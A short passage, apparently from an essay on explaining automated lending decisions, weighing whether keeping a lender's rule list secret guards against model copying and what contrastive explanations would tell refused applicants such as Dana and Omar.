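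Secrecy also gives limited protection against copying. Zhong and colleagues accept that an attacker who asks enough questions can copy a model from its decisions alone. Their attackers could ask 2,000 questions, whereas Dana submits one application and the lender can check that Dana exists. A lender could therefore give real applicants fuller explanations and limit how many applications each person can make, although applicants could still pool their letters.

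Omar could get what he needs without seeing the list if the lender sent him all his contrastive explanations. But a homeowner refused under R1 would learn from such a letter only that correcting either the missed payment or the income would reverse the decision. They would not learn about R2 or the order of the rules, which they might want to contest.
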